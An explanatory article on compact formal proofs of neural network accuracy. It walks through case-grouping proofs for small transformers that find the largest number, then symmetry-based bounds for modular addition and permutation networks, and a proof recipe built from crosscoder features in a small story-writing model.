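Even networks produced by an ordinary training procedure can be hard to certify. The honest networks in the backdoor result are an example, because so many of their weights are random numbers. Networks whose weights were all trained can have a milder form of the same problem. Gross and colleagues name the accumulation of small errors with no known structure as a key obstacle to short proofs about their transformers.

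The inputs to a capable network can also make claims about it hard to prove. Suppose a language model has learned to check, without mistakes, whether a list of true and false values satisfies a formula. Suppose also that each input is the same difficult formula followed by a different list of values, and that the inputs cover every possible list. Proving that the model never answers "satisfied" on these inputs is then exactly as hard as proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. This difficulty does not require the formula to be built into the weights or training to produce anything strange.

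So the reply helps only if the claim does not contain a hard problem of its own and training leaves regularities in the weights that let one calculation settle the claim for many inputs at once. Somebody also has to find those regularities, and they have to account for enough of the right answer's lead over the wrong ones that the rest of the weights could not reverse it even in the worst combination.

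## Grouping inputs into cases: proofs about a transformer that finds the largest number

A checker can use a regularity in the weights to sort the inputs into groups on which the network behaves similarly, then check each group once. Gross and colleagues did this in about a hundred ways for networks that find the largest of four numbers. Their most successful short proof certifies an accuracy of about 95% with a tiny fraction of the work needed to run the network on every input. The same method works for 20 numbers, where there are too many inputs to run them all.

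### From groups to a bound

Suppose a random input falls into group i with probability pᵢ, and the checker has shown that no input in that group scores below hᵢ. With r groups, the expected score is then at least

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + ... + pᵣhᵣ

For accuracy, hᵢ is 1 if the checker has shown that the network gets every input in the group right, and 0 otherwise. The bound is the total probability of the groups that pass. Enumeration is the special case with one input in each group. The empty proof has one group containing every input, with h = 0.

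A single mistake makes h 0 for the whole group, so if the network gets 999 of a group's 1,000 inputs right, the bound still counts none of them as correct. Large groups therefore help only where the network gets every input right.

Running the network on every member of a group would save no computation, so the checker evaluates a stand-in on which the network does at least as badly as on any member. The stand-in can be an impossible input, such as a sequence in which one position holds a 40 for one part of the calculation and a 12 for another, if that combination gives the worst result. The general argument Q has to prove that every real input scores at least as well as some stand-in, so that the computation C only has to evaluate the stand-ins.

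Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Ablation is a common test in interpretability. Researchers replace the parts of a network that their explanation leaves out, for instance with zeros or averages, and check whether the network still performs well. A pessimal ablation uses the replacement values that hurt performance most.

A group can also be infinite. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take one input to a transformer together with a range of small changes to it. They guarantee facts about the network's internal behaviour across that range, such as which positions it gives the most weight. These guarantees apply only near one input, whereas a proof about accuracy needs groups that together cover most of the inputs.

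### Sums of terms that involve few positions

The number of cases can stay small if the network's output is a sum of terms that each depend on only a few positions. Let k, the interaction order, be the number of positions in each term. With n positions there are C(n,k) ways to choose k of them, and with v tokens each choice has v^k possible settings. The checker can therefore tabulate every term with

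C(n,k) · v^k

evaluations instead of v^n. For 20 positions, 64 tokens and terms that each involve two positions, this is 190 × 4,096 = 778,240 evaluations instead of 64^20. Doubling the length to 40 positions roughly quadruples the work, to 3.2 million evaluations, but it squares the number of inputs. The interaction order matters much more than the length. With three positions per term, a network with 20 positions needs about 299 million evaluations, and with four it needs 81 billion.

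The checker can compute the exact average output from these tables. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms share positions, so the checker can average each term separately over that term's v^k settings. It needs only the probability of each setting, which is easy to state if all inputs are equally likely.

Unlike averages, the minima of separate terms can add up to less than the minimum of their sum. Suppose two terms both depend on a position that holds either A or B. The first term is 0 for A and 5 for B, and the second is 5 for A and 0 for B, so their sum is always 5. The averages are 2.5 each and correctly add up to 5. The minima are both 0 and add up to 0, because adding them treats the position as holding A in the first term and B in the second. The result is still a valid lower bound, since no real input can do worse, but it may be far too low.

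The network is right on an input only if the right answer's score beats every other score. An average lead of 5 points doesn't guarantee this for every input, because the right answer could lead by 6 on 90% of inputs and trail by 4 on the rest. To certify a group of inputs, the checker has to show that the smallest lead in the group is positive.

### How the network computes its answer

Gross and colleagues chose the simplest setting in which they could ask whether reasoning about a network can take less computation than brute force. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proofs of this kind still apply only to small models, because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

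The networks are transformers with one layer, a vocabulary of 64 tokens and a width of 32, so they represent each token as a list of 32 numbers. The layer has one attention head, which combines information from different positions. The networks have none of the other nonlinear layers found in most transformers, which make grouping inputs harder. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible ones, in under an hour on an ordinary processor.

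Multiplying the weights together in the right order turns the network into a few lookup tables, which describe three paths from input to output.

The attention-choosing path determines how much each position counts. For each position, the network looks up a score in a 64 × 64 table, using the last number in the sequence and the number at that position. It then raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives four weights that add up to 1.

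The copying path uses another 64 × 64 table, in which each input number has a row of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network takes the weighted average of the rows for the four numbers in the sequence.

The direct path skips the attention head and adds one more row of 64 values, which depends only on the last number. The model outputs the answer with the highest total.

Two smaller tables hold corrections for position, one for the attention scores and one for the copied values.

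Gross and colleagues found the same algorithm in these tables for all 151 networks. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever the number goes up by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, a 50 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a 49. In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. If a 47 replaces the 49, the 50's share rises to about 98%.

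The copying table then mostly favours the number that has the weight. In each row, the value for the number itself exceeds the others by about 22 on average. The pattern fails for numbers below about 7, but these determine the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences.

The remaining terms have little effect. Setting the position corrections for attention to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The entries of the direct path have an average size of about 2.5, which is small compared with a typical gap of 22.

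### The cubic proof

The checker only has to determine which answer scores highest, so it can ignore the division by the total weight, even though that division seems to make every position depend on every other.

Let m be the largest number in the sequence, q the last number and w some wrong answer. Write a(t) for the attention score of a number t, c(t) for the amount by which its copying row favours w over m, and d for the amount by which the direct path favours w over m. Ignoring position corrections, the lead of the wrong answer is

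d + [ e^a(t₁)·c(t₁) + ... + e^a(t₄)·c(t₄) ] / [ e^a(t₁) + ... + e^a(t₄) ]

The network prefers m to w if this is negative. The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it does not change the sign, and the condition becomes

e^a(t₁)·(c(t₁) + d) + ... + e^a(t₄)·(c(t₄) + d) < 0

Once m, q and w are fixed, this is a plain sum with one term for each position.

In the sequence 20, 50, 40, 3, the 50 and the 3 might together contribute −10 to the score of some wrong answer minus the score of the right one, while the 20 contributes +1 and the 40 contributes +4. The total is −5, so the right answer scores higher. Changing the 40 to a 20 gives 20, 50, 20, 3 and a total of −8. Changing the 20 to a 40 gives 40, 50, 40, 3 and a total of −2. The original total is the average of these two, so if both simpler sequences have negative totals, the original must too.

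More generally, a sequence with several different smaller numbers is an average of sequences in which those numbers are all equal, so if the network is right on the simpler sequences, it is also right on the mixed one. Topos Institute's slides describe this with a ranking of numbers by how harmful they are. If the network succeeds when every free position holds some number A, it also succeeds when those positions hold less harmful numbers.

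The checker therefore only needs to look at sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest number m, the last number q and one other number t. It takes each possible m and q, and each possible count j of smaller numbers among the first three positions. For every t below m, it fills those j places with t and checks that m wins. If s values of t pass, then every way of filling the j places with passing numbers also gives a right answer, and the checker adds

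C(3,j) · s^j

sequences to its total. For example, let m be 50, q be 3 and j be 2. If every number from 0 to 49 passes except 49, then s is 49 and the checker adds 3 × 49² = 7,203 sequences out of a possible 3 × 50² = 7,500. At the end, it divides the total by 64^4.

This takes about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million runs. The cases also take less computation than forward passes, because the checker multiplies out the tables once and then mostly looks up numbers in them. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations of m, q and t grows as v³.

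The proof loses some accuracy in three ways. One is that it can reject sequences the network gets right. If the 40 in the example contributed +6, the total for 40, 50, 40, 3 would be +2 and the number 40 would fail. The checker would then no longer count the mixed sequence 20, 50, 40, 3 as correct, even though its total would still be −3.

The checker also has to account for the order of the numbers, which slightly changes the attention weights. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order puts all copies of t together in the positions that get either the most or the least attention, so the checker needs to test only two orders per case. For the position corrections to the copied values, the checker puts all the weight on the worst position.

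Finally, going through all 64 possible answers in every case would bring back a factor of v, so in most cases the checker picks the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each number in the sequence. A stand-in can then combine the advantage of answer 17 in one term with that of answer 30 in another, although no single wrong answer has both.

Despite these losses, the cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 95.31%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%. Gross and colleagues estimate the proof's length at about 2^25 operations (34 million) and enumeration's at 2^47, about 4 million times as long. Their lower estimate for enumeration, 10^12 operations, is still about 30,000 times the length of the cubic proof. With 34 million operations, enumeration could cover only about 500 inputs, enough to certify an accuracy of 0.003%.

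### Sub-cubic proofs

Gross and colleagues then tried to avoid any step that goes through all v³ combinations. The checker can still go through pairs, such as every m with every q, but it can no longer test each smaller number t against each pair.

They solve this by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one group. This may work because attention falls off quickly for numbers below the largest. In the network they examined most closely, the right answer typically leads by at least 7 when all the weight is on the largest number. The copying row of a smaller number can favour some wrong answer by about 43. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much weight, so it can add around 13 to a wrong answer, enough to change the result. A number three below the largest can add only about 1.1, and a number four below only 0.3, so at that distance it hardly matters which number it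 is.

For each m, q and count of smaller numbers, the proof therefore specifies a gap g and groups all numbers at least g below m. The checker looks up the most attention any member of the group can attract and the most harm any member's copying row can do. These two maximums may come from different numbers, as in the stand-in that is partly a 40 and partly a 12. If the right answer still scores highest, the checker counts all the sequences whose smaller numbers belong to the group.

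The proof counts a sequence as a mistake if its second-largest number falls inside the gap. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and in this network they exclude about 6.9% of all sequences. Finding the best gaps can take longer than enumeration, but the proof only has to list them and check that they work.

#### The mean+diff trick

The checker also has to combine tables that share an index. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g, where f depends on the last number and the wrong answer, and g depends on the wrong answer and the largest number. Finding the smallest lead exactly means checking all 64³ = 262,144 combinations of the three indices. Minimizing f and g separately takes 2 × 64² = 8,192 steps, but the two minimums may come from different wrong answers.

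Here is an example with two wrong answers, two last numbers and two largest numbers:

| | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|
| f, one last number | 10 | 0 |
| f, another last number | 12 | 4 |
| g, one largest number | −8 | 2 |
| g, another largest number | −6 | 4 |

The right answer leads by 10 − 8 = 2 for A and 0 + 2 = 2 for B, so it always wins. Adding the separate minima, 0 and −8, gives a lower bound of −8 on the lead, which is too low to prove that the right answer wins.

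The mean+diff trick moves most of f to g before taking minima. The average of f over the last numbers is 11 for A and 2 for B. Adding these averages to g gives 3 and 5 for A, and 4 and 6 for B, so the minimum is 3. The rest of f, its difference from the average, is never below −2. The bound is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, which is lower than the true value of 2 but still positive, so it proves that the right answer wins.

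The trick is always valid, but it helps only if f varies little with the last number. Gross and colleagues had learned by studying the network that this was the case. Using the trick raised the certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

#### Rank-one approximation

Most of the remaining work is multiplying out the tables. The 64 × 64 attention table is a product of four smaller tables of weights. Computing all its entries takes a number of operations proportional to v²d, where d is the width.

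If attention depends only on the size of a number, as in the algorithm the network has learned, the table has rank one. Each entry is then the product of one value for its row and one for its column, so 128 values determine all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits a table into such rank-one pieces in order of size. In the 151 networks, the largest piece of the attention table was on average about 620 times as large as the next. Its row values were nearly constant, so the last number hardly matters, and its column values rose steadily with the size of the number.

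The checker can handle this main piece exactly and cheaply, but it must also bound the remainder without multiplying it out. It needs the largest difference between two entries in the same row, because attention weights depend only on differences between scores. For a product of two tables A and B, Gross and colleagues use the fact that

largest difference in a row of AB ≤ sum over k of |Aₖ| × (largest difference in row k of B)

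where Aₖ are the entries in the corresponding row of A. Suppose that row is (2, −1), and the rows of B are (3, 5, 4) and (1, 1, 2). The row of the product is (5, 9, 6), with a largest difference of 4. The formula gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The checker computes the differences in B once and reuses them for every row of A, so it never has to multiply the tables.

The direct path can be split up in the same way. Bounding the remainder with the row-difference formula gives a certified accuracy of 63.3%, while a general-purpose bound based on singular values certifies only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

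### Results for four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks. These were enumeration, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants. Each variant combines one of five ways of treating the direct path, one of ten ways of treating the remainder of the attention table, and a choice of whether to use mean+diff when combining the paths.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for the main types of proof. Here n is the number of positions, and operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of 2. All figures come from the latest version of the paper, in which enumeration takes 2^47 operations and the bounds are lower than those the team first announced.

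| Proof | Growth of the work | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | v^(n+1)·n·d | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³n² | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²n² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²n² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | v²n² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²n² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
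| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²n² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | v²n² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | v²n² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

Gross and colleagues estimated the number of operations by running their code on placeholder tables with a size but no contents and adding up the arithmetic each step would need. For a singular value decomposition, they counted only the work of checking the result.

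Moving from enumeration to the cubic proof is by far the best trade-off in the table, since it removes nearly all the work and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Moving from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof makes the proof about 16 times shorter but lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points.

The rows below that save almost no computation at this size. The proof with the weakest bound, 0.283, takes about as many operations as the sub-cubic proof that certifies 0.702. One reason is that all these proofs still contain the term v²d, because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying table without multiplying it out. The shortcuts for attention and the direct path make those parts of the calculation grow more slowly with the size of the network, but the whole proof still needs the v²d operations for the copying path.

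These rows are more useful as a test of the explanation that attention depends only on size. A checker that relies on this explanation and uses as little computation as possible on the rest of the attention table certifies less than a third of the inputs, even though the main rank-one piece is hundreds of times larger than anything else in the table. This is because the checker has to assume that many small errors all act in the worst direction.

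### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table shows how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues define this unexplained dimensionality as the number of values one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if all the proof's assumptions about its structure were true.

Enumeration assumes no structure, so any of the 16.8 million inputs could produce any list of 64 scores. That leaves about 1.07 billion (2^30) values to determine. The cubic proof assumes that the network combines five tables through attention. Three of the tables have 4,096 entries each and the two for position have 256 each, for a total of 12,800 values (about 2^14). Assuming a table has low rank reduces the number further.

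Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, which they take as suggestive evidence that understanding a network helps to shorten proofs about it. In the table, this evidence comes mostly from the gap between enumeration and all the other proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions varies only between 2^12 and 2^13, and one of the two proofs with the fewest is slightly longer than most of the others.

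The measure also counts what a proof assumes, regardless of how well the assumption fits the network. A poor rank-one approximation would lower the count as much as a good one, and the difference would appear only in the certified accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs using the rank-one approximation, certified accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to rank one. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for about 40% of the variation in certified accuracy.

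### Longer sequences

With four numbers, checking every input is quick, so a shorter proof is unnecessary. Gross and colleagues therefore trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, including one set with 128 tokens instead of 64, and reused the same proof strategies.

| Positions | Tokens | Estimated true accuracy | Operations for enumeration | Operations for the cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
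|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 (exact) | 2^47 | 2^25 | 0.953 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 0.941 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 0.882 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 0.884 | 0.561 |

Beyond four positions, the true accuracy is an estimate from samples. The certified bounds involve no sampling.

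For 20 numbers, the cubic proof covers all 64^20 sequences with 1.6 million cases. It takes about half a billion (2^29) operations and runs in under two minutes, only about 16 times as long as the proof for four numbers. It guarantees that the average network of this kind is right on at least 88.4% of all sequences.

Grouping inputs this way gradually makes the proof less precise as the sequences get longer, partly because of how the checker counts them. If the largest number is 50 and one of the 50 smaller numbers fails the check, the count for two free places falls from 50² to 49², or by 4%. With 18 free places, it falls from 50^18 to 49^18, or by 30%. The test also becomes stricter. The checker may have to check whether the network picks a single 50 over eighteen 49s, a sequence that hardly ever occurs at random. With the attention scores of the four-number networks, the 50 would get only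 about 16% of the weight in that sequence. If the 49 fails that test, the checker discards every sequence with 18 smaller numbers that contains even one 49, including many that the network gets right.

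## Nonlinear layers and learned features: how far case grouping extends

In the networks that find the largest number, multiplying through removed the division that ties all the positions together. Most transformers also contain layers of ReLUs or similar units, which multiplication can't remove. Researchers have grouped inputs through a ReLU layer in two kinds of algebraic task, relying mostly on the task's symmetry. For language models, they so far have only a recipe for a proof.

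### How a ReLU brings the exponential back

A ReLU neuron adds up contributions from many features of the input and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Suppose one feature contributes 3. If the other contributions add up to 0, this feature raises the output from 0 to 3. If they add up to −5, the output stays at 0. The feature's effect depends on all the others together, so the checker can no longer tabulate it separately. The interaction order k has risen to n, and the formula C(n,k) · v^k now gives v^n, the number of possible inputs.

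For a single neuron, the checker could still group inputs by their total. But each neuron in a layer has its own total, and a layer of 512 neurons has up to 2^512 on-off patterns.

Linear steps avoid this problem because the checker can multiply any number of weight matrices into one. Gross told Filan that this would be feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. He agreed that with nonlinear steps between the matrices, the work becomes much the same as doing all the forward passes.

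### Addition on a clock with 59 hours

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to verify what a ReLU layer does without running the network on every input. Their network adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. It is a one-layer transformer whose attention always gives both numbers the same weight, so its only nonlinear step is a layer of 512 ReLUs. It gets all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs right, which is easy to confirm by running it. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but had treated the layer as a black box.

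The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59, so adding 59 to a leads back to the same point. It does this for a few values of k, called frequencies. The network the team examined most closely uses four, numbered 12, 18, 21 and 22.

For each frequency, the network averages the points for a and b. The midpoint lies at angle k(a+b)/2 (or exactly opposite, which doesn't change the result). The ReLU layer has to double this angle to get k(a+b).

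Each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle at which it is most sensitive. Apart from a scaling factor, its output is ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)), and it adds this to the score of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phase on the output side is almost exactly twice the phase on the input side, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under a curve. Over the full circle,

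∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer.

The saving comes from a symmetry of this integral. An integral over a full circle has the same value wherever it starts, so one can replace φ with θ − k(a+b)/2. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ), which no longer involves a or b, and the second becomes cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)). Expanding the second factor gives a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels between the two halves of the circle, which leaves

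cos(k(a+b−c)) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ dθ

The remaining integral is ⅔ whatever a, b and c are, so all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an answer reduce to a single case. Gross explained to Filan that the argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the layer uses, as long as the integral is positive.

The real layer has a limited number of rectangles of uneven width, so the checker has to bound the difference between their total area and the integral. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance δ from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2δ. Adding up these differences gives an error bound that uses only the phases and widths and holds for every a, b and c. Computing the bound takes a few operations per neuron. A second term accounts for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

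Yip and colleagues apply this bound after splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear, so a table can handle it. The bounds below are for the |x|/2 term and are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

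The layer's input table has 512 × 128 weights, so multiplying all 3,481 inputs by it takes about 228 million multiplications. One pass over the weights and one over the inputs would take about 69,000 steps. The computation needed for the proof grows roughly like this sum, which Gross writes as P + N.

The team trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron has the same main frequency on its input and output sides. These 100 networks give 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 82% of them the layer closely approximates the integral. The median bound there is 47% of the size of the integral, and nearly all the bounds are non-vacuous.

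Even so, the bounds in the table are 10 to 16 times the true errors. The rectangles overshoot the curve in some places and undershoot it in others. These errors largely cancel in the real network, but the checker has to add them up as if they all had the same sign. Gross told Filan that the team knew which phases the network had learned but not why those phases gave such a good approximation.

The bound also covers only the main part of the layer's output. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which helps most in those cases. As a result, a formula in which the signal never fades accounts for 98% of the variation in the network's scores, while the formula with the fading signal accounts for only 86%. A proof about accuracy would have to include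 this weaker response, the layer's bias terms and the paths that skip the layer. Yip and colleagues list most of these as future work, so they have bounded the error of an integral but have not yet proved how often the network is right.

### Combining permutations

Wu and colleagues proved bounds on accuracy for networks with one layer of 128 ReLUs. In the main task, the network receives two permutations of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

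Their explanation uses small sets of arrows. Five arrows can be arranged in four-dimensional space with the same angle between every pair, as three can in a plane. Every permutation of the five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that shuffles the arrows in the same way. In the simplest case, the network has a neuron for each ordered pair of arrows, 25 in all. The first input determines how strongly the pair's first arrow contributes to the neuron, and the second input does the same for the second arrow.

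Changing the first input only shuffles the first arrows, and changing the second input only shuffles the second arrows. Every pair of arrows has a neuron, so the shuffled neurons are the same collection in a different order. The network therefore produces the same 120 scores for every input, attached to different answers, and the right answer always has the same lead. This means a single forward pass shows whether the network is right on all 14,400 inputs. On the clock, the equivalent property would be that the score of c depends only on c − a − b.

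This holds exactly only for an idealised network, so the proof has four steps:

1. The certificate labels each neuron of the real network with its arrows. The checker builds the idealised network from these labels and confirms that it has the required symmetry.
2. One forward pass through the idealised network gives M, the lead of the right answer.
3. For each of the 14,400 inputs, the checker computes a limit L on how far the real network's scores could shift against the right answer.
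4. The certified accuracy is the fraction of inputs for which M is greater than L.

If M is 10 and L is 6 for some input, the real network must get that input right. If L is 12, the checker counts the input as a mistake.

The third step still visits every input, but it does less work on each. A forward pass combines 128 neurons into 120 scores, which takes 15,360 multiplications. The checker instead measures the overall size of the 128 activations and of their deviation from the ideal, then multiplies each size by a worst-case factor for the output weights, computed once for all inputs. This removes a factor of 120 from how the work scales, but the measured saving is much smaller. The checker took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input.

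Out of 100 trained networks, 45 received a bound of at least 95%. Most of the others received 0%, and the average was 50.4%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some, certain pairs of arrows have no neuron, so shuffling changes the collection. In others, the neurons compare the arrows with different directions, but the symmetry requires one common direction. For the 55 networks that do fit, the average bound was 91.7%.

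The team also built a checker from a rival explanation. Earlier researchers had noticed that each neuron's weights stay nearly constant across certain blocks of permutations. This is true of all 100 networks, but many different weights fit that description. Because the checker's bound must hold for the worst of them, it was 0% for every network.

Proponents of the rival explanation had altered parts of a network, for instance by flipping the signs of some weights, and saw the effects they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53, where no such blocks exist because 53 is prime, and the effects went in the same direction, so the experiment did not distinguish the two mechanisms. A bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the bound may have been looser than necessary, but it is hard to get a bound near 100% from a wrong explanation.

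The method works less well on other groups. The explanation did not fit 48% of networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Networks miss more pairs of arrows when the smallest usable set of arrows is large compared with the group. The team also tried to bound the networks' loss, which accounts for how confident each answer is, but got no meaningful result.

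### Symmetry in language

Both of these tasks come from the mathematics of symmetry, and Filan asked how much could carry over to language. Gross answered that symmetry in the addition network means that some differences don't matter and some things behave alike, and that he would expect both in language too. Synonyms should behave alike, and so should two capitalisations of the same word. A checker could treat two texts that differ only in these ways as one case.

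But merging similar words saves far less than the symmetry of the clock does. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 had an exact twin, merging the twins would reduce the number of possible 1,000-token sequences from about 10^4,699 to 10^4,398, which is still far too many to check. Merging helps more with a fixed list of texts, but only if the list contains many near-duplicates. Gross guessed that this simple merging would leave a bound intact, and that most existing interpretability results that go further would destroy it. He had not tested either guess on a large model.

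### A proof from a trained dictionary

People worked out the explanations for addition and permutations by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to start from an automatically trained explanation instead. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features trained on the activations of many layers at once. For each token, it gives a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each feature has a separate pattern of activations for every layer, so the same list is meant to describe the token throughout the network.

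The proof tests this claim layer by layer. Let u be the list of strengths for some token, and let Dₗu be the activations that the dictionary predicts at layer l. Let fₗ be the function that layer l computes, and let εₗ be a bound on the distance between the predicted and the real activations. The checker first measures the distance at the input, ε₀. For each later layer it uses the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The detour goes through fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u), the result of running the layer on the previous prediction:

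εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. For example, if the previous distance is at most 0.1, Kₗ is 3, and the new mismatch is 0.2, the new distance is at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. After the last layer, the checker adds the distance between the final prediction and the correct output to get an upper bound on the network's loss. Multiplying by Kₗ at every layer can make this bound grow quickly with depth.

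Computing the mismatch directly would mean running the layer for every token, which would save no computation. The recipe therefore replaces the layer with a sum of functions, each depending on the strength of one feature. The checker can prepare these functions in advance and look up their values for each token. It must then bound the interaction error, which is the difference between the layer's true output and this sum.

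For a ReLU layer, the recipe picks each neuron's dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution, and computes the neuron's output as if no other feature were active. Suppose three features contribute 5, −1 and 0.5. The dominant feature alone gives 5, while the true output is 4.5. Since a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, the other two features can change the result by at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the checker allows for an error of that size. If the contributions were −5, 1 and 0.5, the output would be 0 with or without the smaller features, but this simple rule would still allow for an error of 1.5.

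*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses the same quantity to measure how strongly features interact. A feature's interaction with the dominant one is the size of its contribution to the neuron multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights.

The recipe still has gaps. In the experiments, the dominant feature at a neuron can differ from token to token, and finding it requires comparing the contributions of all the active features. The researchers expect that a compact proof could allow for this because many tokens have similar patterns of dominant features, but they have not built one. They have also covered attention only partially, and have not covered layer normalisation, which rescales activations.

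### The experiment on a story-writing model

The researchers tested how far one feature dominates the contributions to a neuron in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Their crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the network. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. At a neuron with this share, the checker must allow for an error more than twice as large as the dominant contribution.

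They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all other features. The dominant share rose to 60% with almost no loss in how well the dictionary reproduced the activations. It reached 80% when they accepted a 20% larger reconstruction error, and 92% when they accepted a 25% larger error. At a share of 80%, the allowance for error is a quarter of the dominant contribution.

To test whether the dominant features account for what the layer does, the researchers removed all the others at every neuron in the second layer. The model kept 63% of its full-dictionary performance with a moderate penalty and 10% without one.

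The figures of 80% and 63% come from different crosscoders. The 80% crosscoder had a penalty five times as strong as the other's. Even with all its features, it preserved only half as much of the second layer's performance as the crosscoder without a penalty. The dictionaries also describe later layers poorly. On a scale where 0 means deleting the layer's output and 1 means leaving the model unchanged, the full dictionary scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

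The researchers report non-vacuous bounds for individual ReLU layers, but not for the whole model. The penalty reduces the error from interactions, but some of that reduction comes with a less accurate dictionary, which adds its own error to the proof.

### Pairs and triples of features

The recipe compares each feature with the dominant one, so it looks at features two at a time. Filan asked why a checker would not also have to consider triples, or five features that behave strangely together. Gross answered that a checker can consider groups of any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Without considering pairs, the checker could not determine which feature is strongest at a neuron. If 100 features were active, it would have to treat each as the strongest in turn and count the other 99 as full-size errors. Pairs are the smallest groups that avoid this, and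 Gross considers them a sensible default. He compares them to the quadratic term that physicists keep when they approximate a complicated function and drop higher-order terms.

Three features can interact even when no two of them do. For example, if each feature is either 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y + z − 2) outputs 1 when all three features are 1 and 0 otherwise. A search for interacting pairs would miss this interaction.

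The proof would remain valid if the checker ignored triples, but its bound would be less precise. If the checker treats x as dominant, it predicts an output of 0 and allows for an error of 2, because y and z contribute 1 each. The true output of 1 is within that range. If a model relies on many such neurons, the allowances add up until the bound is vacuous.

Checking every triple would be expensive. A dictionary of 1,536 features has about 1.2 million pairs and 603 million triples. Gross's plan is to measure the interactions first and consider triples only where the error from pairs is large. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a related extension, which keeps the few strongest features at each neuron and works out their joint effects exactly. For two features with contributions p and q, and ignoring the bias, the joint effect is

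ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)

This is 0 if p and q have the same sign. If p is 5 and q is −3, it is 2 − 5 − 0 = −3.

The published measurements do not show how often triples matter. The researchers compared their measure with a standard method that divides each neuron's output among single features and groups of features. They used groups no larger than pairs, so the method counted the effects of all larger groups as effects of pairs.

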